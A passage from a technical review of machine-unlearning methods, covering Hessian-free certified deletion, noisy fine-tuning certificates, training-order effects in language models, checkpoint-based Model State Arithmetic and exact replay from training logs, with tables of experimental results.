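The finished vector has p entries. The owner deletes z by adding this vector to the parameters, or many points by adding all their vectors, and then adds noise to provide the certificate. "Hessian-free" means the method never forms or inverts the Hessian, although it still multiplies Hessians by vectors.

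To prepare for deletion requests, the owner has to compute n vectors of p numbers each, which takes time of the order n²p, and store them. For ResNet-18, one vector takes up about 43 megabytes, so the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would need more than two terabytes. The vectors also contain information about individuals, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that users could keep their own vectors and submit them with a deletion request. If each user has many records, one vector per user is enough.

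### How the errors add up

Qiao and colleagues prove that adding the vectors gives the same estimate whether the points are removed together or one after another, but the true effects of removing points don't simply add up.

With full-batch training, a constant step size and a convex loss, each vector converges to the influence estimate, because the recursion converges to the point where Ha equals ∇f/n. The sum of the vectors therefore underestimates the true change, as the influence estimate does. In the earlier least-squares example with equal inputs, the sum misses a fraction r/n of the true change, so the error grows at least as fast as r².

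The published error bound is much more optimistic. It grows only in proportion to r and shrinks exponentially, by a factor of ρ per training step, where ρ is the largest factor by which a step can multiply a gap. The proof assumes step sizes that decrease geometrically but treats ρ as a constant below 1. As the steps get shorter, each one changes the gap less, so ρ approaches 1 and the error stops shrinking.

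The first experiments used 1,000 MNIST images, a logistic regression with a heavy penalty of 0.5, and a convolutional network with 21,840 parameters. After 30% of the images were removed, the updated logistic regression was at a distance of 0.21 from the retrained one, compared with 0.25 for both the influence estimate and a Newton step. For the network, the distance was 0.90, and the predicted changes in loss on the removed images had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual changes.

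When the researchers deleted 20% of the images one at a time, test accuracy was 0.25 percentage points lower than with retraining for the logistic regression and 2.25 points lower for the network. The certificates had ε = 1 for the regression but ε = 100 and δ = 0.1 for the network, values that give practically no protection.

The 200 deletions from the network took 0.03 seconds in total, whereas retraining after each one took 692 seconds in total. But preparing the vectors took 534 seconds, enough time for about 154 retrainings. The method helps when many requests arrive separately and each must be handled immediately. If all 200 people requested deletion on the same day, a single retraining would take 3.5 seconds, which is faster than preparing the vectors.

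The next table shows the results for ResNet-18 after the removal of 50 images from each dataset.

| Task | Removal fraction | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, updated | Retraining time | Preparation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 0.1% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 469 s | 185 s |
| CelebA, gender | 0.5% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 88 s | 32 s |
| LFW, recognising 29 people | 5.1% | 80.9% | 71.9% | 77 s | 85 s |

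Each vector takes 185 seconds to prepare, so preparing them for all of CIFAR-10 would take 107 days. On LFW, preparing a single vector took longer than retraining the network. The nine-point loss on LFW coincided with both unstable training and the largest removal fraction, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

The same CIFAR-10 test also shows that a network's distance from the retrained one can be a misleading guide to its accuracy. Gradient ascent on the removed images left the parameters only 0.11 away from those of the retrained network, but test accuracy fell to 41%. Fine-tuning on the retain set kept accuracy at 79% but left the parameters 2.21 away. The network updated with stored vectors was 0.06 away.

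### Whether it really needs no convexity

The recursion never inverts the Hessian, so it runs on any twice-differentiable loss, convex or not. Without convexity, though, its guarantee may not be useful. In any direction where the loss curves downward, I − ηH enlarges the gap, and both the stored vector and its error can grow with every step, as in the rewinding bound.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they know of no popular non-convex problem that satisfies all the conditions of their main theorem. They found that step sizes above 0.1 could increase the error substantially. Their results on test loss and deletion capacity assume strong convexity.

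*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the point being removed, so a typical point needs less noise than the worst-case one. With noisy training, the full certificate covers only ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty. According to the paper, the main obstacle for deep networks is controlling the effects of individual points during non-linear training.

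### Noise at every step

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe noisy fine-tuning as the typical way to certify unlearning for non-convex losses. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that assumes neither convexity nor smoothness. This version enforces the necessary limits by clipping, which shortens any vector that exceeds a set length.

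The owner first clips the trained parameters to length C₀. Each of the K steps that follow computes a gradient on the retain set, clips it to length C₁, takes a step of size η and adds fresh Gaussian noise. Two runs from different clipped models begin at most 2C₀ apart, and without weight decay each step adds at most 2ηC₁, whatever the loss looks like. The noise required at each step is then

σ = 3√(ln(1/δ)) · (C₀ + C₁ηK) / (ε√K).

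The noise per step falls at first as K grows, because many draws together hide the initial gap. Their combined standard deviation over K steps is σ√K, which is at least 10.2 times C₀ at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Adding all the noise at once, without any training, would take a standard deviation of 9.7 times C₀. Spreading the noise out therefore takes more noise in total, but the gradient steps can repair some of the damage along the way.

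For example, let C₀ = C₁ = 1 and η = 0.01. The best number of steps is C₀/(ηC₁) = 100, with σ of about 2.0. The parameter vector starts with a length of at most 1. In a network with a million parameters, each step adds a noise vector about 2,000 long, while the clipped gradient moves the parameters by at most 0.01.

Koloskova and colleagues also analyse fine-tuning with weight decay λ, which makes the influence of the starting point fade exponentially, but their simple formula requires ηλ to be between 1/2 and 1. At that strength, weight decay shrinks the parameters by more than half at each step, leaving less than 0.1% of their trained values after ten steps.

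None of these formulas includes the fraction of data removed, so the certificate is the same for removing one point as for removing half of the data. It compares the unlearned network with a retrained one that has gone through the same noisy fine-tuning. Mu and Klabjan call this a weaker guarantee than closeness to the retrained network without that fine-tuning. The certificate can still hold when the noise ruins both networks.

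### Why accuracy collapses

Koloskova and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing baselines, but *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports much worse results with it. Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

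They also derive a lower limit on the noise that this kind of proof can certify, however many steps the owner takes. For the example above with almost no weight decay, the limit is again about 2.0, so a more careful calculation within the same framework would hardly help, though a different proof might.

Part of the problem is that the clipping argument makes the results from any two starting points hard to distinguish, including a trained network and a random one. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained network misses a target accuracy in 1% of runs, then at ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the same procedure from random parameters misses it in at most about 2.7% of runs. The procedure would then train a network from scratch, so it could not be much faster than retraining. This reasoning fails when ε is large, because the two failure rates can then be far apart.

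Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with Δ, a limit that the distance between the original and retrained networks exceeds only with a small, stated probability. Both networks use the same random seeds, which should keep them closer together. The guarantee now depends on the removal fraction again, because a larger or more one-sided forget set will usually increase Δ. Dolgova and Stich estimate Δ empirically, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is correct. The only proven limits on this distance for a network grow exponentially in the rewinding bound.

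### Adding noise to one block at a time

The second change divides the parameter space into k orthogonal blocks. The method adds noise to one block at a time while freezing the others, then finishes with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network on the retain set. This fine-tuning cannot weaken the certificate because it doesn't use the forget set. With ten equal blocks, each step adds noise to a tenth of the dimensions, so for the same σ the noise vector is about a third as long as it would be if noise were added to all dimensions at once.

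A fixed privacy budget can cancel this saving. The proof measures privacy loss by the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and adds up the losses of all blocks. If ten blocks share the budget equally, each gets a tenth of it, so σ² must be ten times as large by the lower limit above. The noise vector in each step is then as long as before. It becomes shorter only if the total ε rises or the owner can prove that the two networks are closer within each block than overall.

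Dolgova and Stich nevertheless report that using blocks substantially reduces the loss of accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both random and single-class deletions. They used the same Δ for ordinary noisy fine-tuning, so a smaller assumed distance does not explain the difference. Freezing the other blocks may help by preserving most of the trained network while the active block recovers from its noise. However, each block needs its own series of noisy steps before the final fine-tuning begins.

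## Saved checkpoints and training logs in large language models

DeltaGrad saves the parameters and the gradient at every training step. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, that is 28 gigabytes per step, which is impractical over hundreds of thousands of steps. Developers do keep occasional checkpoints to resume training after a failure, and they can log the order of the data with little overhead. Two recent methods use these records in place of an estimated Hessian. The records also preserve some of the training history, which affects how well unlearning works in language models.

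### The same data in a different order

Developers typically train a language model on web text first, then in separate stages on instructions, specialist facts and refusals of dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether "local" methods, which use only gradients on the forget set, can match the retrained model without knowing the order of the stages.

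The proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than data points. Each stage minimises a squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the parameters that the previous stage produced. Suppose a single parameter starts at 0 and the penalty is as strong as the loss, so each stage ends halfway between its starting point and its target. With a target of 1 in the first stage and 2 in the second, the parameter goes to 0.5 and then to 1.25. In the reverse order, it goes to 1 and stays there. Every stage has a strongly convex loss, but the order affects the result because the stages minimise different losses.

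Gradient ascent on the forget set then widens the gap between the two models. If the forget-set loss has curvature 2 and the step size is 0.05, each ascent step multiplies the gap by 1.1. After 50 steps, the gap grows from 0.25 to more than 29, so the two models cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its guarantee may begin only after many steps of gradient ascent, and because a squared loss has no maximum, that many steps would ruin a model whatever its training history. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners avoid long runs for this reason, and they test short runs on language models.

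The researchers started from five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained four versions of each in stages on instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals. The first three stages always came in that order, while the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. The researchers then unlearned the refusals. Without the refusal stage, all four versions have the same training sequence, so unlearning should bring them to the same retrained model, apart from differences due to random seeds.

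The table shows how much one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of 21 refusal phrases. A negative number means refusals became more likely.

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last (the paper's text mentions one exception, but its table contains two). Side effects also depended on the order. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on grade-school maths problems differed between orders by 24 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 28 for Qwen2.5 14B.

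The four models started from different refusal probabilities, so the size of the drop doesn't show which one ended closest to the target. But for the two smaller Llama models, two of the orders gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning, which still diverged within a few steps. Yu and colleagues did not train the shared retrained model, so they measured how much the unlearned models disagreed but not how far they were from the target. They repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest models.

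In a separate test, they taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model one refusal and two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 prompts, in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the two harmful wordings. Both wordings became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording became less likely.

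Yu and colleagues conclude that a method cannot match the retrained model if it ignores the training history and uses only forget-set gradients. Their result does not cover methods that use the retain set or prepare for deletion during training. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) develops certified unlearning for models that learn one task after another. The same kind of penalty links the tasks, and the proof again relies on a Lipschitz Hessian. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) instead keeps the trained model fixed and varies the order of later deletion requests.

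### Subtracting what an earlier checkpoint learns

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use one piece of the history, a checkpoint w₀ from before the model's training on the forget set. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), fine-tunes this checkpoint on the forget set alone, which gives parameters w_F. It then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change from the final parameters w. If some of the retain set is available, it also fine-tunes the checkpoint on a sample of that, which gives w_R, and adds a multiple of the second change:

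w_new = w − α(w_F − w₀) + β(w_R − w₀).

The sample drawn from the retain set is usually as large as the forget set, so computation grows with the number of removed points rather than the size of the whole dataset. Rewind-to-Delete, by contrast, has to train on the retain set again.

MSA assumes that the forget set moves the parameters in about the same direction at the old checkpoint as it did during the actual training. This can fail even when the model only estimates an average. Suppose 8,000 retained values average 6, 2,000 forgotten values average 2, and the checkpoint is at 0. The final model is at 5.2 and the retrained one is at 6. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the forgotten values moves it from 0 to 2, so subtracting any positive multiple of this change moves the final model down, away from 6. In the actual training, the forgotten values pulled the estimate down because the other data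 had already pulled it above 2.

The retain vector can correct this. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the retained values moves it from 0 to 6. With α and β both equal to the removal fraction, 0.2, the result is 5.2 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 6, which is the retrained value. Training a neural network doesn't simply average its data, so no such formula gives the right α and β. Rezaei and colleagues choose them by trial.

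The loss in this example is strongly convex, so a lower bound on curvature is not enough to justify the assumption. Smoothness limits how much the forget-set gradient can differ between the two points, but after long training that limit can be far larger than the gradients themselves. MSA therefore has no error bound, and the evidence for it is experimental.

An older method by Thudi and colleagues also used gradients from an earlier checkpoint, along with a penalty that made the training path easier to undo. According to Rezaei and colleagues, its results seem to get worse without that penalty. MSA doesn't use such a penalty, so developers can apply it to existing models.

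### TOFU: removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors

TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, and its three standard forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 of those authors. To score an answer, Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the most similar candidate from the true answer, the retrained model's answer and some wrong answers. GPT-4o's choice matched a human's in 96% of the 200 decisions checked.

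The table gives three percentages for Llama 3.2 1B. The first is how often the model avoided the true answer about a removed author, and the second is how often it matched the retrained model's answer. The third is how often its answer about a retained author was closest to the true or the retrained model's answer. NPO is a form of gradient ascent that weakens as the forget set becomes less likely. The method in the last row uses the same kind of subtraction as MSA, but fine-tunes the final model instead of a checkpoint.

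| Method | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 78 / 99 / 98 | 80 / 98 / 98 | 82 / 98 / 98 |
| MSA | 65 / 35 / 97 | 81 / 43 / 88 | 81 / 44 / 85 |
| NPO | 60 / 40 / 97 | 72 / 29 / 88 | 66 / 25 / 92 |
| Vector from the final model | 62 / 40 / 94 | 67 / 33 / 79 | 85 / 25 / 46 |

When two authors were forgotten, the methods performed about equally, since a difference of five points is only two of the 40 questions. When 20 were forgotten, MSA matched the retrained model much more often than the other two methods did. But its score on the retained authors fell from 97% to 85% as the forget set grew, and NPO did better on them when 20 authors were forgotten. A larger forget set means more fine-tuning steps, which may produce a longer vector with more side effects.

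The vector from the final model did far more damage at 10%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a model gives a noisier estimate of the forget set's effect once it has already learned that set. The checkpoint alone doesn't explain MSA's results, because knowledge of the retained authors fell sharply when they computed the updates of NPO and four other methods at earlier checkpoints and added them to the final model.

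MSA matched the retrained model's answers less than half the time. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because a model trained without any information about an author can only produce made-up answers, and these might differ from one retraining to the next. Rezaei and colleagues do not report a comparison between two retrained models.

They also chose α and β using a score that includes the match with the retrained model, measured on 15% of the data. They tuned the other methods on the same score, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But an owner without a retrained model cannot compute that score and would need another way to choose α and β.

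### How old the checkpoint can be

OLMo 2 is a family of language models with public checkpoints, so researchers can test how early a checkpoint MSA can use. Rezaei and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and trained it further on three benchmarks.

TOFU was one of them, with 10% of its authors to remove. RESTOR contains false statements about well-known people and other entities, which make the model forget what it knew. Unlearning should restore the correct answers to 1,051 questions. MUSE-Books has 29 books, four of which the model must forget. Its attack score measures membership inference, where 0.5 again means random guessing and 1 means a perfect attack.

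| Checkpoint used by MSA | TOFU, matches retrained | TOFU, retained authors | RESTOR, correct answers | MUSE, retained knowledge | MUSE, attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 31% | 64% | 45.7% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 1.8 trillion earlier | 40% | 85% | 46.2% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 trillion earlier | 44% | 85% | 47.3% | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 trillion earlier | 45% | 83% | 47.6% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
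| Immediately before | 42% | 82% | 47.8% | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Original model, no unlearning | 14% | 94% | 37.6% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 99% | 100% | 49.8% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

A checkpoint 300 billion tokens old worked about as well on TOFU as the latest one, but the oldest did clearly worse. On RESTOR, even the oldest checkpoint recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy, and the latest recovered 84%. The best competing method answered 40.3% of questions correctly. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements leave an especially distinctive trace in the parameters, which is easy to subtract. Without a retain set, MSA raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.3% to 64.0%, close to the retrained model's 64.8%.

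On MUSE-Books, the older checkpoints made the model forget too much. Rezaei and colleagues count any attack score below the retrained model's as full success, but a score of 0.04 is so far below 0.5 that an attacker could identify the forgotten text almost as easily as with a score of 1. The latest checkpoint gave 0.37, fairly close to the retrained model's 0.45. With Llama 3.1 8B, MSA scored 0.52 and the retrained model 0.51.

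The books may also have been in the original web data, as Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge. If so, both the checkpoint and the retrained model had already been trained on them, and the test measures only whether MSA can undo the extra exposure.

In all three benchmarks, the forget set was introduced at the end of training, during fine-tuning or continued pretraining. To test an earlier exposure, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. MSA avoided the true answers 83% of the time with a checkpoint from before TOFU, as often as the retrained model, and 73% of the time with a checkpoint from between the two stages. When TOFU appeared both before and after the web text, checkpoints from before the first exposure again worked best.

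Twenty million tokens is very little compared with pretraining. If a document appeared early in pretraining, or many times throughout it, the only checkpoint that predates it might be a nearly untrained model. MSA has not been tested in that situation. Even the 10% removal covers only 400 short examples, a tiny part of the model's training data.

*Unmerge* (2026) builds on the same kind of arithmetic, but it uses the forget set's inputs to each layer to construct the vector it subtracts, rather than fine-tuning a separate model on the forget set. It also measures how close the remaining change in parameters comes to the change that retraining produces, whereas Rezaei and colleagues compare only the models' behaviour.

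### Replaying the run from a log

Abdullah X (2025) proposes in *Unlearning at Scale* to repeat the training exactly, but without the removed data. Training programs usually process data in small groups called microbatches and add up the gradients from several of them before updating the parameters. For each microbatch, the system writes a 32-byte record containing the random seed, the learning rate, the step number, a marker for whether an update follows, and a fingerprint of the ordered example identifiers. A separate file links the fingerprints to the identifiers. The log contains no text, gradients or parameters.

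For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and the identifier file took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The checkpoints are still needed, and they must include the optimiser's internal state as well as the parameters.

To remove data, the owner loads a checkpoint from before the first removed example and replays the log from there. The replay keeps retained examples in their original places and replaces each removed example with a dummy of zero weight, which adds nothing to the gradient. The loss must be a sum over the examples, because an average would give the remaining ones more weight. If every example in an update is a dummy, the replay skips that update.

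Replay from a clean checkpoint is exact because two runs that start from the same state and receive the same inputs reach the same state after one step and, by induction, after every later step. Replay needs neither convexity nor a Hessian because it never estimates the effect of the removed data. It therefore introduces no error that flat or downward-curving directions could magnify, and its accuracy does not depend on the fraction of data removed. The bound in *Rewind-to-Delete* can grow exponentially because its checkpoint may already contain the influence of the forget set, whereas a clean checkpoint contains none. Replay also preserves the order of the training stages.

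The induction fails if the same inputs can produce slightly different outputs. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The owner therefore has to keep the same hardware type, software versions, number format and random seeds, and use only operations that give the same result every time.

### What the exactness tests compared

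The first version of *Unlearning at Scale* demonstrated replay only in a small test on a CPU. The 2026 revision added continued training of two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, with each run on a single GPU. Replays without any deletion reproduced the original runs exactly.

X tested deletions of 0.1% to 10% of the data. For each deletion, it trained a reference model with dummies in place of the removed examples, then ran the replay from a data store that no longer contained those examples. The reference and replayed models matched in every parameter, including all 2.8 billion in the largest model, and in the optimiser's state. This shows that the replay doesn't need the removed records, but the two runs share most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the shared code.

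On the smallest model, X also tests two other ways of training on the same retained data. One drops the removed examples from their microbatches, as the 2025 version proposed, and the other packs the retained examples into new, full microbatches. The table gives the distance of each resulting model from the reference model.

| Examples removed | Share of the run replayed | Distance with dummies | Distance with examples dropped | Distance with data repacked |
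|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early | 100% | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, from the middle | 80% | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 41% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

Removing 20 examples led to about the same distances between models as removing 1,013, so the amount of data removed does not explain them. The more likely cause is the number of steps over which small numerical differences could grow. A neural network has no single minimum that all three procedures would reach, so retraining can produce different sets of parameters, and anyone proposing an exact method has to specify which retraining it reproduces.

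The TOFU run provides little evidence about forgetting. The average probability of the correct answers about the authors in the 400 removed examples was 16.8% before exact removal and 16.7% after. The probability for retained authors was only 16.5%, while a separately trained public model reached 88%. X used a hundredth of the peak learning rate that Rezaei and colleagues used, so the model had probably learned few of the facts in the first place.

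### When the removed data came early

Replay saves time only if all the removed data appeared late in training. With 5% of the examples removed at random, the replay of the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. For the Llama model, the replay took 1,715 seconds and the original run took 1,723. Both replays had to start from the beginning.

This is typical of scattered data. If r removed examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the first of them appears on average after a fraction 1/(r + 1) of the run. Even with a checkpoint immediately before it, the expected share to replay is

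r/(r + 1).

The expected share of the run that must be replayed is 50% for one removed example, 95% for 20 and 99% for 100, almost regardless of the size of the dataset. Removing a hundred documents scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens would require nearly a full retraining, although the removal fraction is close to zero. If training makes several passes over the data, the replay is even longer, because every example appears in the first pass. By contrast, removing the last 203 examples in the table required replaying only 41% of the run.

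The 2025 version suggested handling urgent requests with an influence update, using a diagonal or K-FAC curvature estimate, until the replay finishes. The revision reports no results for this update. X also has not shown that replay stays exact on several processors. Large language models train on thousands, and the replay would have to combine their gradients in the same order. Developers must also set up the logging before training begins, so the method cannot remove data from models that have only ordinary checkpoints.
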